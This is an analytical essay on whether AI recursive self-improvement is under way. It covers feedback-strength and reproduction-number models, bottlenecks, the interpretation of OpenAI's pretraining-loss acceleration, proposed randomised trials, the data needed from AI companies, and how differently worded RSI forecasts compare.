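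The return to research is how much progress a given increase in effort produces. If efficiency grows at a steady percentage rate while research effort also grows, the extra effort must be just enough to offset the rising difficulty. The return is then the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that efficiency triples every year. They assume that effort, which includes staff and computing power, also triples every year, so the return is ln 3 / ln 3 = 1.

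Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. A model's score rises by about 6.5 points whenever its training computation grows by a factor of e (about 2.72), or about 4.5 points per doubling. They assume that better algorithms raise the score in the same way as more computation.

That leaves the middle term, for which they have almost no evidence. They therefore ask how large it would need to be:

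1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

Each extra point of capability would have to raise research effort by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

A rough check suggests that the real effect is smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it wasn't clear that AI made engineers any faster. Suppose that AI has since raised research effort fourfold, as Anthropic's own research staff estimated for their output. The average gain per point is then

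ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.087

or about 9 percent. Multiplying the three terms gives 1 × 6.5 × 0.087 ≈ 0.56, well short of one.

Even this may be too high, because the fourfold figure is probably an overestimate and people's work is only one input to research. If AI had only doubled research effort, the result would be 0.28. The staff were also describing Mythos Preview, which is not the model whose score marks the end of the period.

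However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. As a hypothetical example, if the first eight points had raised research effort by 40 percent and the last eight had supplied the rest of the fourfold gain, the recent effect would be 13 percent per point, for a strength of 0.85. Cunningham and colleagues do think the effect is growing, and point out that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They therefore don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

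### What one different input does

The result depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving, and published estimates vary widely. In the table, only the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency changes, while the tripling of research effort, the 6.5 points and the fourfold uplift stay fixed. All four rates come from estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, but they use only the second to calibrate their model.

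| Yearly gain in efficiency | Return to research | Extra effort needed per point | Feedback strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% | 0.47 |
| 3 times | 1.00 | 15% | 0.56 |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% | 0.64 |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% | 1.18 |

With tenfold progress, the strength rises to 1.18, and the same evidence implies that acceleration already sustains itself. But this is only a sensitivity check, because the last row combines figures that aren't directly comparable. The threefold estimate covers pretraining, the first and most general stage of training, in models from 2012 to 2023. The tenfold estimate, which Ho published in February 2026, covers every stage of training. The estimate of growth in research effort is based mostly on data on staff and chips between 2022 and 2025.

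If algorithms have recently improved faster because companies put much more into research, dividing the new rate of progress by the old growth in effort overstates how productive research is. Effort probably has grown faster, since OpenAI reported a hundredfold rise in the share of its research computing that its coding agents use. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, the feedback strength would be 0.81 with effort growing fivefold a year, and back at 0.56 with effort also growing tenfold. A sound estimate should use inputs that all cover the same period and the same kind of progress.

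### How bottlenecks lower the number

Even a correct estimate might not hold for long, because elasticities change. As chips or another essential input runs short, the elasticity of discovery with respect to capability falls, and the feedback can drop below the threshold even while the models are still improving.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, works out how much the need for human labour limits research. Suppose that AI can do a fraction α of all research tasks and has unlimited computing power, while a fixed staff does the rest. Compared with what the staff could do alone, research output can rise at most by a factor of

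1 / (1 − α)^(1 / (1 − σ))

σ measures how far extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another. If it can't make up for any, σ is zero and the formula becomes Amdahl's law, so automating 90 percent of the tasks makes research at most ten times as productive. With σ at 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the same automation could make research up to about 370 times as productive. Human work limits the gains in both cases, but in the second the limit would hardly matter for years. Nobody has measured σ well enough to choose between these values, and Tadepalli allows for anything from 0 to 0.83.

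AI might also speed up only some kinds of improvement. If the code that runs a model already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, no agent can make it more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until AI has exhausted the kinds of improvement it is good at.

A third limit comes from the size of training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that pretraining algorithms had improved about 2.5 times a year for the largest models but only 1.5 times for small ones. Some discoveries may therefore help only when a company also has more chips, in which case a laboratory with a fixed number would progress more slowly than past trends suggest. Cunningham and colleagues counter that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected to have more chips every year. A laboratory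 that knew its supply was fixed, they argue, would look for algorithms that make better use of small runs.

### More workers and more skills

Tadepalli also argues that a single measure of AI progress hides two requirements. AI must become able to do a larger share of research tasks (capability), and it must do each task with less computation (efficiency). If only efficiency improves, the laboratory gets more AI workers but still waits for people to do the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, the same number of AI workers has to cover more tasks. Each requirement has its own return to research, and both returns must exceed one.

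Tadepalli combines four estimates of how quickly the computation needed for a fixed level of performance falls. They imply that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year. The staff of AI companies grows by a factor of about 2.4 a year. The return is the ratio of the logarithms of these two factors, 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07. Each doubling of cumulative research therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the factor of 2 needed for gains to compound.

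The paper measures capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. Since 2023, this horizon has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the research work that only people could do before. Excluding the part of the growth in time horizon that came from more computation, the return is 3.45, far above one.

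All of these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations from their plausible ranges. In 49 percent of them, both returns exceeded one. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, partly because some of the growth rates come from different periods. The analysis also leaves out computing power for experiments, which may be the most important bottleneck.

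The return of 1.07 is consistent with the strength of 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI helps research now, when people still do much of the work. Tadepalli's condition describes where the process leads if AI keeps taking over tasks at the recent rate. So the feedback could be too weak for gains to compound in 2026 and become strong enough later.

### A reproduction number for improvements

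*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* reaches the same kind of threshold by a different route. Burtsev measures capability, x, on a scale where equal steps mean equal percentage cuts in the cost of research tasks. The speed of progress is then

speed = r × f(x) × (boost from AI)

where r stands for outside resources such as staff and money, and f(x) falls as research gets harder. Consider a small step forward in capability. The step makes research harder, which lowers the speed by a fraction σ, the "hardening" of the frontier. (This σ has nothing to do with Tadepalli's.) Better AI also raises the speed by a fraction χa. The gain a is what AI could add to research if nothing got lost, and χ is operational closure, the share that reaches the next system. The step speeds up progress overall if χa is greater than σ, or in other words if

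R = χa / σ > 1

Burtsev calls R the recursive reproduction number. It plays the same role as k, the number Yudkowsky borrowed from nuclear reactors.

In the earlier comparison, the company with weaker agents and careful engineers made its research 16 percent more productive, while the company that lost most of its agents' discoveries gained 4 percent. If each step also makes research 10 percent harder, R is 0.16 / 0.1 = 1.6 for the first company and 0.04 / 0.1 = 0.4 for the second.

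A simple sum shows what the number means. Suppose that an outside push improves a system by 10 units and that each gain leads to another half as large in the next cycle. The total is

10 + 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 20

The feedback has doubled the effect of the push, but then it dies out. If each gain led to another 1.2 times as large, the series would run 10, 12, 14.4 and so on, and would keep growing for as long as the ratio held. (In Burtsev's full model, a one-time lead below the threshold also fades as the frontier hardens, but the threshold is the same.)

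### Fast below the threshold, slow above it

Outside resources, r, speed up progress, but they don't appear in the formula for R, so they don't change whether one gain leads to a larger one. A company that triples its budget every year may advance quickly even with an R of 0.5, at which feedback doubles the effect of everything it spends. It will slow down when the budget stops growing. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, which use made-up parameters, R never reaches one, but feedback still brings the later of two capability milestones forward from 96 years away to 74.

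A loop above the threshold can still be slow. If each cycle's gain is 1.1 times the one before, gains that start at 1 percent will take about seven cycles to reach 2 percent, which is more than three years if each cycle lasts six months. In the meantime, further improvements may become so much harder to find that R falls back below one. The loop would then have compounded for years without producing anything dramatic.

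A group of laboratories can also be above the threshold even if each would be below it on its own. Suppose two laboratories each turn a gain of 10 into a further gain of 7 for themselves, so each has an R of 0.7. If they also learn from each other's papers, products and former employees, a gain of 10 at one might add 4 at the other. When both start with a gain of 10, each gets 7 + 4 = 11 in the next cycle and 12.1 in the one after, so R for the pair is 1.1. If the laboratories became more secretive and each passed on only 2, R for the pair would fall to 0.9 and the gains would die out, even though each laboratory's own R would still be 0.7.

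### The time each cycle takes

Most economic models of this feedback treat it as continuous, so that any improvement immediately speeds up research. If the feedback strength stays above one by a fixed amount, their equations reach infinity at a finite date. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord objects that a company has to design, train and test a new model before that model can help with the next one. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time.

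A finite number of finite gains can't add up to infinity, so a system could reach infinity by a certain date only if it completed infinitely many cycles before then. The cycles would have to shorten quickly enough for their total length to stay finite. If they last 1 year, then 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, they all fit into two years, and even a system that gained one fixed unit per cycle would reach infinity by then. If they last 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length grows without limit, and no system would reach infinity by any date, however quickly its gains grew.

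In Yudkowsky's example of researchers who run on the chips they design, computing speed reached infinity after three years because the doublings took 18 months, then 9, then 4.5, and so on. If designing and making a new chip always takes at least a month, the first five doublings still take just under three years, but each later one takes a month. Computing speed then grows exponentially at a constant rate of about 4,000-fold a year.

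Ord also shows that a feedback strength above one is only a local test. If A improves at a speed proportional to A × log A, its elasticity is always above one and its growth rate always rises, yet it doesn't reach infinity in finite time. A feedback strength that is above one now may also fall later. Cunningham and colleagues' condition can therefore show that progress is currently sustaining its own acceleration, but not how far it will go.

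This may matter little in practice, since hardly anyone expects AI to become infinitely capable. Ord accepts that an equation that eventually fails may still describe progress well over an enormous range of capabilities. He also warns that feedback could be dangerous without any lasting acceleration. If it simply made research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress, and governments and safety researchers would have a tenth of the time to respond. A process below the threshold for compounding is therefore not necessarily safe.

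### Feedback through chips and money

The calculations above hold the supply of chips fixed, but AI can help design better chips, and the money it earns can buy more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research fields in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes faster than exponential if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. As with the two laboratories, a field that couldn't sustain acceleration alone may do so with help from the others.

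In a simple simulation based on recent trends, Davidson and colleagues assume full automation of software research and just 5 percent automation of research elsewhere. Growth in the model becomes infinite within six years. Real feedback takes time, so that date is better read as the point by which growth becomes extremely fast. No company has achieved the full automation of software research that the result assumes.

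Loops that include hardware are more likely to sustain themselves but take longer. Forethought puts the chance that improvements could sustain acceleration alone at 50 percent for software, about 65 percent for chip technology and about 80 percent for chip production. But new software can reach every chip in a data centre within hours, while a new chip factory takes years to build. Local resistance can add to the delay. Cunningham and colleagues report that it led to at least 20 American data centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

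Including money in the loop also changes what counts as outside help. If an AI company buys chips with what its models earn, the purchase is feedback. If investors pay for the chips in the hope of future profits, the purchase relies mostly on outside help, though better models may have encouraged the investment. Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investment still funds much of AI companies' spending, so rapid growth in chips doesn't show that the economic loop is already strong.

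Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. This counters the view that any task left to humans must prevent an explosion, but it depends on a pace of automation that some people doubt.

### Lambert's "lossy self-improvement"

Nathan Lambert argues in *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026) that AI models have become central to their own development but that friction will prevent a rapid takeoff. He expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. In his view, RSI requires a closed loop, improvements that get bigger each time, and no loss of efficiency along the way. He describes three kinds of friction that prevent these conditions from holding.

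The first is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving one score, such as how well a model predicts text, but a better score doesn't always make a model more useful. Lambert thinks that the best researchers stand out by making many ideas work together, and that over 90 percent of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in gaining the last 1 to 3 percent of performance. Cunningham and colleagues similarly show that AI's progress at optimising algorithms could accelerate without any acceleration in its broader abilities, which matter more to the economy.

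The second friction is that extra agents add less and less. Copies of the same model tend to have the same ideas, and someone has to find work for them. A researcher can usefully direct three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 tasks a day. An experiment by METR, which Cunningham and colleagues describe, also showed diminishing returns. Agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which human labour costs roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent gained. The agents' first improvements cost much less than that, but progress had almost stopped after a few thousand dollars. This result comes from a single run on one task.

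The third friction is the struggle over resources. An AI company's leaders must divide its chips between research projects and paying customers, and Lambert doubts that they would hand billions of dollars' worth of computing to AI models working without supervision. He considers this friction small but thinks better models won't remove it.

Lambert's third assumption is stricter than necessary, because a loop can lose much of its benefit to friction and still compound. Suppose that AI could make research 40 percent more productive with each step, but friction wastes half of that benefit. If each step also makes research 15 percent harder, R is 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.15, or about 1.3, so the gains still grow. To rule out compounding, Lambert would need to show that the losses are large enough to bring R below one, and he doesn't try to measure them in his essay.

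Readers raised two further objections in the comments on Interconnects. One asked whether companies could turn much of their research into tasks that are easy to check, which large numbers of agents already do well. The other asked whether the friction is permanent or "just today's bottleneck", since models may get better at dividing up research among themselves. If they do, both a and χ will rise.

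Estimates of the return to research based on historical data already include a good deal of the friction Lambert describes, because human researchers also duplicate one another's work, compete for chips and chase misleading scores. The estimates may still be too high for AI, because a thousand copies of one model are probably more alike than a thousand people. The extra friction needed to stop acceleration depends on which estimate is right. Tadepalli's efficiency return of 1.07 would fall to one if friction reduced it by about 6 percent. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's 2025 estimate for language models is 1.89, which friction would have to cut by almost half.

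## Can anyone tell from outside which kind of progress is happening?

Outsiders can see how quickly AI models improve, but they can't easily see why. A company gets better models sooner if it buys more chips, hires more researchers or raises its budget, but also if its current model has become better at research. The figures that AI companies had published by late 2026 don't separate these causes. The companies could separate them with a controlled experiment, but none has published one.

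A steep curve can't settle the matter. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev works out how fast a small lead in capability grows when his reproduction number, R, is close to one:

growth rate of the lead ≈ vσ(R − 1) / (1 + vσRτ)

v is the speed of progress, σ is how quickly research gets harder, and τ is the time a gain takes to return in a new system. If vσ is 0.5 a year and τ is half a year, then with an R of 1.1 the lead grows by about 4 percent a year and doubles in some 18 years. It shrinks at about the same rate if R is 0.9. Gains compound only in the first case, but if a company tripled its supply of chips every year, that growth would completely hide the difference.

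### OpenAI's pretraining-loss record

The most striking recent evidence of acceleration is a record that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published in November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It measures how well each model, after pretraining, predicted the next token of a text. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln p, which is 0.69 for a probability of one half and zero for certainty. The average over a long text is the pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity.

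GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave the correct token rose from 37 percent to 40 percent and then 47 percent.

METR's Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, plotted the losses of 13 OpenAI models against their release dates. OpenAI had measured the losses on the same set of files, taken from its own codebase and kept out of training. They fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the breakpoint and about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. They left an unreleased internal model out of the fit.

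The ratio is large partly because the earlier slope is shallow. At 0.022 a year, loss falls by about 0.07 between late 2022 and the breakpoint, yet GPT-4 alone improved on GPT-3.5 by about 0.08. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss then barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. So the first line averages a sharp drop and a long plateau. That early drop equals about half a year's progress at the 2026 rate, and OpenAI achieved it before AI agents could help with research.

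The measurement may also have distorted the curve. Mowshowitz raises the possibility that OpenAI didn't correct for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. If a model's total loss on a file is 900, its average loss per token is 0.90 when the file is divided into 1,000 tokens, and about 0.95 when it is divided into 950 longer ones. An uncorrected switch to longer tokens with GPT-4o would make progress before 2026 look slower than it was, though it wouldn't explain the later fall.

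Toby Ord worries that the curve's whole shape is an artefact, and OpenAI concedes that it had little held-out data. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the result. Another possibility is that some of the test files contain AI-written code. Newer models have probably seen more such code in training, so they might predict it better without being more capable in general.

### Why loss might have fallen faster

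More computing power is the most obvious possible cause. Each doubling of effective computation, meaning the computation used for training multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, normally lowers loss by less than the one before. Over a short stretch, though, the reductions are roughly equal, so making loss fall seven times as fast takes about seven times as many doublings a year. If the effective computation behind OpenAI's models had been growing fourfold a year, it would have to grow about 16,000-fold a year (4^7), which is impossible. If it had been growing only 1.3-fold a year, 6.3-fold growth would be enough. A company that doubled its training computation and tripled its algorithmic efficiency every year would almost reach that.

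If a company uses a better algorithm to train a cheaper model instead of a better one, its loss stays flat while its research advances. OpenAI's effective computation may well have stalled in this way. Mowshowitz also notes that GPT-4.5, which was unusually large, had about the same loss as the later GPT-5.5. OpenAI could therefore reach that level well before the breakpoint, apparently by training a bigger model.

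In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw combines these points into an alternative to the idea that AI caused the acceleration. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and then used the chips it had accumulated. Greg Brockman had described one new model, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but considers it the explanation that others must improve on and criticises METR for leaving it out.

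A backlog of unreleased improvements can produce a sharp bend in the graph even if research never speeds up. Suppose that each year researchers find improvements that together lower loss by 0.05, but none of them reaches a released model until the third year, when all of them do. The graph shows no progress for two years and then a fall of 0.15.

Better data could have the same effect. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The test used far less computation than a frontier model needs, and it doesn't show what OpenAI changed in 2026. It also doesn't show whether people or models improved the data. If a model wrote or filtered the text that trained its successor,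 better data would be part of a feedback loop.

A single discovery, such as a better network design, would normally lower loss once, and then the old slope would resume. The METR fit shows a change of slope instead, but its second line covers only about nine months. If a company introduces one discovery in stages, or applies it to larger and larger models, the result can look like a steady decline for that long.

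AI-driven research probably can't explain the start of the acceleration. OpenAI must have trained the first models it released after the breakpoint some time earlier, using methods that people had mostly developed before then. Its agents' running hours first exceeded its researchers' working hours in June 2026, four months after the breakpoint. Pachocki expected AI to help produce a burst of pretraining advances as soon as 2027, which suggests he didn't think it had already happened. Agents may well have contributed to the later models, but the loss figures can't show how much.

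The backlog explanation fits the timing best. If it is right, loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up its old ideas and spare chips. If loss keeps falling at the 2026 rate for several more years without faster growth in chips and staff, the explanation will be much harder to defend.

### Better prediction and better research

Even if AI had caused the fall in loss, recursion would require the resulting models to be better at research. Loss is an incomplete measure of research ability because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Anthropic's chief science officer raised the same limitation when he released his company's own loss curve in December,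 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

Loss can also fall faster while capability improves at its old pace. METR researchers noted on 5 December that OpenAI's loss data break from their trend but that two capability measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index and MCI, do not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports their tentative explanation, which is that models differ in how much they gain from producing more tokens. Whatever the reason, a sevenfold change in one measure with no visible change in two others is weak evidence that AI has become much better at improving AI.

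Capability scores can also speed up suddenly. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist began in 2024, compares the Epoch scores of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025, and many people credited coding agents. Nobody had credited agents with OpenAI's speedup, because they weren't good enough yet. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies got the same one-time boost from reasoning training and that Anthropic got it later.

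This explanation needs only one cause, and it explains why neither company sped up twice. It doesn't rule out that agents helped Anthropic, since the data are sparse and a new training method and a new research tool can arrive together. Epoch AI had the same difficulty with the earlier acceleration, which appeared on three of the four measures it examined. Companies had begun to use more reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and longer written reasoning within the same few months, so Epoch AI couldn't cleanly separate their effects.

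METR has also looked at unreleased Anthropic models, but it could publish very little of the data. Another LessWrong user redrew METR's graph of these models in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) and found that a jump at the first Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep, fits it. METR had rejected a jump with no change in slope. A bigger model could explain the jump, and internal use of that model could explain some of the steeper slope, but faster growth in chips could too.

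### Can AI choose better experiments?

A more direct approach is to test whether AI does some part of research better than people. Choosing experiments is especially useful to test, because a model that picks more informative experiments eases the shortage of chips.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI model needs half as much computation as a company's researchers to reach the same results. Suppose also that the company spends its research money efficiently, with 60 percent going to experiments. In the simplest economic model, doubling the efficiency of all its experiments would multiply its total research effort by 2^0.6, or about 1.5. A real company would probably gain less, because some ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones.

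One test found that AI was still worse than people at judging research plans. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and compared their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for another human and 50 percent for guessing. With only 92 pairs, the standard error on the 60 percent is about 5 points. The test scored agreement with researchers rather than how the research turned out, so a model could lose points for being right where the researchers were wrong. It also didn't test choosing experiments, and a model might be excellent at finding the next experiment on a defined problem but mediocre at judging which problem is worth a year's work.

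A model could choose experiments better than any person and still complete only one step of the loop. Someone would have to use its discoveries to build a better model, then check whether that model made discoveries more easily.

### The missing experiment

A company could test which kind of progress is happening by applying Yudkowsky's outside push. It would give some teams a better AI model, keep everything else the same, and see whether their advantage over the other teams grew. Cunningham and colleagues call for a randomised trial of how extra capability affects productivity, and several rounds of such a trial would show whether the gains compound.

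All the teams would try to improve the same capable model through further training, better data and a better scaffold. In the first round, a randomly chosen half of the teams would use an older model as their research assistant, and the other half would use a newer one. Every team would have the same number of people and the same computation budget to cover both its agents and its experiments. Otherwise, the teams with the newer model might do better only because they used more computation.

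At the end of the round, evaluators would score the models on hidden tests, including tests of research ability, without knowing which team had produced which model. From the second round on, each team would use its own improved model as its assistant. Teams would therefore have to start with a model good enough to do research, which rules out a tiny model trained from scratch.

Suppose the teams with the newer assistant are 2 points ahead after the first round. If their lead then grows to 2.4 and 2.9, each gain is producing a larger one, and extra money can't be the reason because both groups have the same budget. If the lead shrinks to 1.6 and 1.3, the better assistant helped but the effect is fading. One round couldn't distinguish these cases, because both groups start with the same model and the leading group has to look for harder discoveries only after it has made the easy ones.

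Comparing groups also removes some false signs of recursion. For example, researchers get better with practice, so every team might speed up even if its AI model never changed. Because each team keeps its assigned assistant for a whole round, nobody can hold back the tasks that suit AI best, as developers did in METR's second trial.

The main obstacle is cost. If the progress of similar teams typically varies by 30 percent around the average, reliably detecting a 20 percent difference would take about 35 teams in each group. Teams would also have to keep their discoveries secret from one another, which a company racing its competitors would hate. And an experiment small enough to afford might miss discoveries that work only in very large training runs.

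Cunningham and colleagues suggest replacing the human researchers with AI agents, which would make many repetitions affordable. Agents could repeat the inconclusive ignition test of AIDE² dozens of times. But this would measure a loop without people, and the answer might differ for the mixed teams that do the work now. A company could also stagger its teams' access to each new model, with teams getting it in random order a few weeks apart. That would cost very little and measure the immediate benefit of a better model, but not whether the benefit compounds.

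### What companies would have to publish

Without an experiment, outsiders can only try to subtract the effect of chips and staff from total progress. Cunningham and colleagues published a list of the data this requires. The table shows the main items and what was public in late 2026.

| Data needed | What it would help show | What was public |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation of models since 2024 | Whether a gain came from algorithms or chips | Loss curves from OpenAI and Anthropic, which give results but not costs |
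| Numbers of researchers and engineers, by seniority | Growth in human effort | Outside estimates of total staff |
| Computation used for experiments, by field and year | Whether chips limit research | Outside estimates, including about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 |
| Computation used to run AI for research | How much of the effort AI supplies | OpenAI's figures on agent use and its growth |
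| Total research spending and changes in input prices | A check on the growth of effort | Outside estimates of spending on computation |
| Productivity with randomly assigned models | The causal effect of better AI | Surveys and counts of code |
| Returns to AI, human and mixed labour on real training problems | Which work AI can take over | Benchmarks and single projects |
| Algorithmic gains at several sizes of training run | Whether discoveries depend on more chips | Outside studies |

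OpenAI partly met the request on 18 November 2026, when it published measurements of agent use relative to labour costs, how its researchers spend their time, how many experiments they run, and how its models score on a capability index. Because these cover inputs, activity and results at the same company, they are more useful together than separately. But the company was changing many things at once, so it is hard to tell from these measurements what caused the results. Surveys and counts of code don't solve this problem because, as METR (2026) warns, neither translates easily into research productivity.

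The amount spent on running AI for research shows how much one missing number can matter. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the growth of research effort is an average of the growth of each input, weighted by its share of spending:

growth of effort = Σ (share of spending × growth of input)

Suppose that in one year a company doubles its staff, triples its computation for experiments and uses ten times as much computation to run agents. If these inputs take 30, 60 and 10 percent of its spending, total effort triples. If they take 20, 40 and 40 percent, effort grows about 4.5-fold. (The formula uses logarithms, so the first total is 0.3 ln 2 + 0.6 ln 3 + 0.1 ln 10 ≈ 1.1, which is ln 3.)

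If algorithmic efficiency also triples, the return to research is 1.0 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. The same progress therefore looks like the result of productive researchers in the first case and of a much larger research effort in the second. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on this share at any AI company.

Where companies can't run experiments, Cunningham and colleagues propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computation, and with twice of both. If a manager expected 10 percent more progress from doubling the researchers alone but 80 percent more from doubling both, computation would be the main constraint, and adding AI researchers would achieve little until the company had more computation. The answers would be guesses, but they would come from people who regularly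 decide whether a project needs more researchers or more computation.

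## How does loose use of the term distort forecasts?

Forecasts of recursive self-improvement (RSI) often concern different events. In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In August 2025 a small group of AI experts gave a median 20 percent chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, and a group of skilled general forecasters gave 8 percent. Clark's prediction could come true, and OpenAI could reach its goal, without AI progress becoming three times as fast. A reader who treats all of these as forecasts of RSI will therefore mistakenly think that Clark was at least three times as confident as either group about the same event.

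### Three forecasts and what would settle them

Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, describes the event he forecasts in two ways. At the start it is a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor", and at the end it is a frontier model that "is able to autonomously train a successor version of itself". The second is easier to settle because a company could let a model try, whereas people could argue about the first without anyone trying it. Clark gave Axios a third description that week, in which someone tells the system to make a better version of itself and it does so without help. Only this description requires the successor to be better. Without that requirement, a model could produce a successor by rerunning its own training program unchanged, which would not be a milestone.

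A fair trial would give a frontier model a goal and enough chips, forbid the staff to intervene, and compare the model it produces with the original. Few companies would want to risk a full training run on such a trial. Clark expects a demonstration with a smaller model within a year or two, but warns that frontier models may be harder because they cost so much more. A small demonstration therefore shouldn't settle his forecast.

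Clark's evidence is stronger for engineering than for research. On CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing the results of published papers, the best score rose from about 21.5 percent in September 2024 to 95.5 percent in December 2025. On PostTrainBench, where agents post-train small models, the best agents scored 25 to 28 percent in April 2026, compared with 51 percent for versions that people had trained. Clark concludes that AI can automate much, perhaps all, of AI engineering, but that nobody yet knows how much of the research it can do. Because of that doubt, he gives only 30 percent for 2027. If the event hasn't happened by the end of 2028, he thinks that will reveal a fundamental deficiency in current methods. Stating this in advance is useful, though a miss could also have a more ordinary cause, such as a shortage of chips.

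OpenAI's date is a target, and the company has not said how likely it is to meet it. When Sam Altman announced it in October 2025, he said, "We may totally fail at this goal", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* also quotes him as saying that OpenAI would "define what that means". In September 2026 OpenAI described the goal as a researcher that can work "under human supervision", so the company could meet it with people still involved in the process.

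OpenAI will also judge whether it has met the 2028 goal. It relied on its own measurements when it declared that it had achieved its earlier goal, the "research intern", and said that the system could do tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Outsiders had no agreed test for checking this. For the 2028 goal to be a real forecast, OpenAI would have to publish beforehand the tasks and how much supervision is allowed.

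METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute put the most carefully worded question to a panel of eight experts and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. The panel estimated the chance that effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

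That is a far bigger change than readers may take "three times as fast" to mean. If effective compute grew tenfold a year in the earlier period, it grew a millionfold in six years. To match that in two years, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year.

The question doesn't require AI to be the cause. A huge increase in spending on chips would count too, although the panel thought a sharp acceleration in that spending unlikely. No benchmark covers such a wide range of models, so METR's definition relies on the judgement of a hypothetical group of experts who compare the models' economic value. Even so, METR saw signs that some participants had understood the terms differently.

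The panel's two-year period has to begin by January 2027 to end before 2029. If a model first becomes able to build its successor in late 2028, Clark will have been right, but almost all of the panel's last possible period will already have passed. A forecaster could give 60 percent to Clark's event and 8 percent to the panel's without contradiction.

The panel's forecasts came closer together when METR described a concrete ability. When asked to suppose that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters raised their median from 8 to 18 percent, while the experts' median barely changed, at 20.5 percent. This suggests that much of the gap came from different expectations about what AI would be able to do.

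### What the forecasting sites count as self-improvement

The rules for resolving a public forecasting question can differ a great deal from what its title suggests. Metaculus' *When will OpenAI first report that an AI system has achieved …* (2025) asks when OpenAI will report that a model has reached the High and Critical levels of self-improvement in the company's safety framework. In one 2025 snapshot, with 45 forecasters, the medians were December 2028 for High and September 2031 for Critical. In another, with 42 forecasters, they were April 2029 and October 2032.

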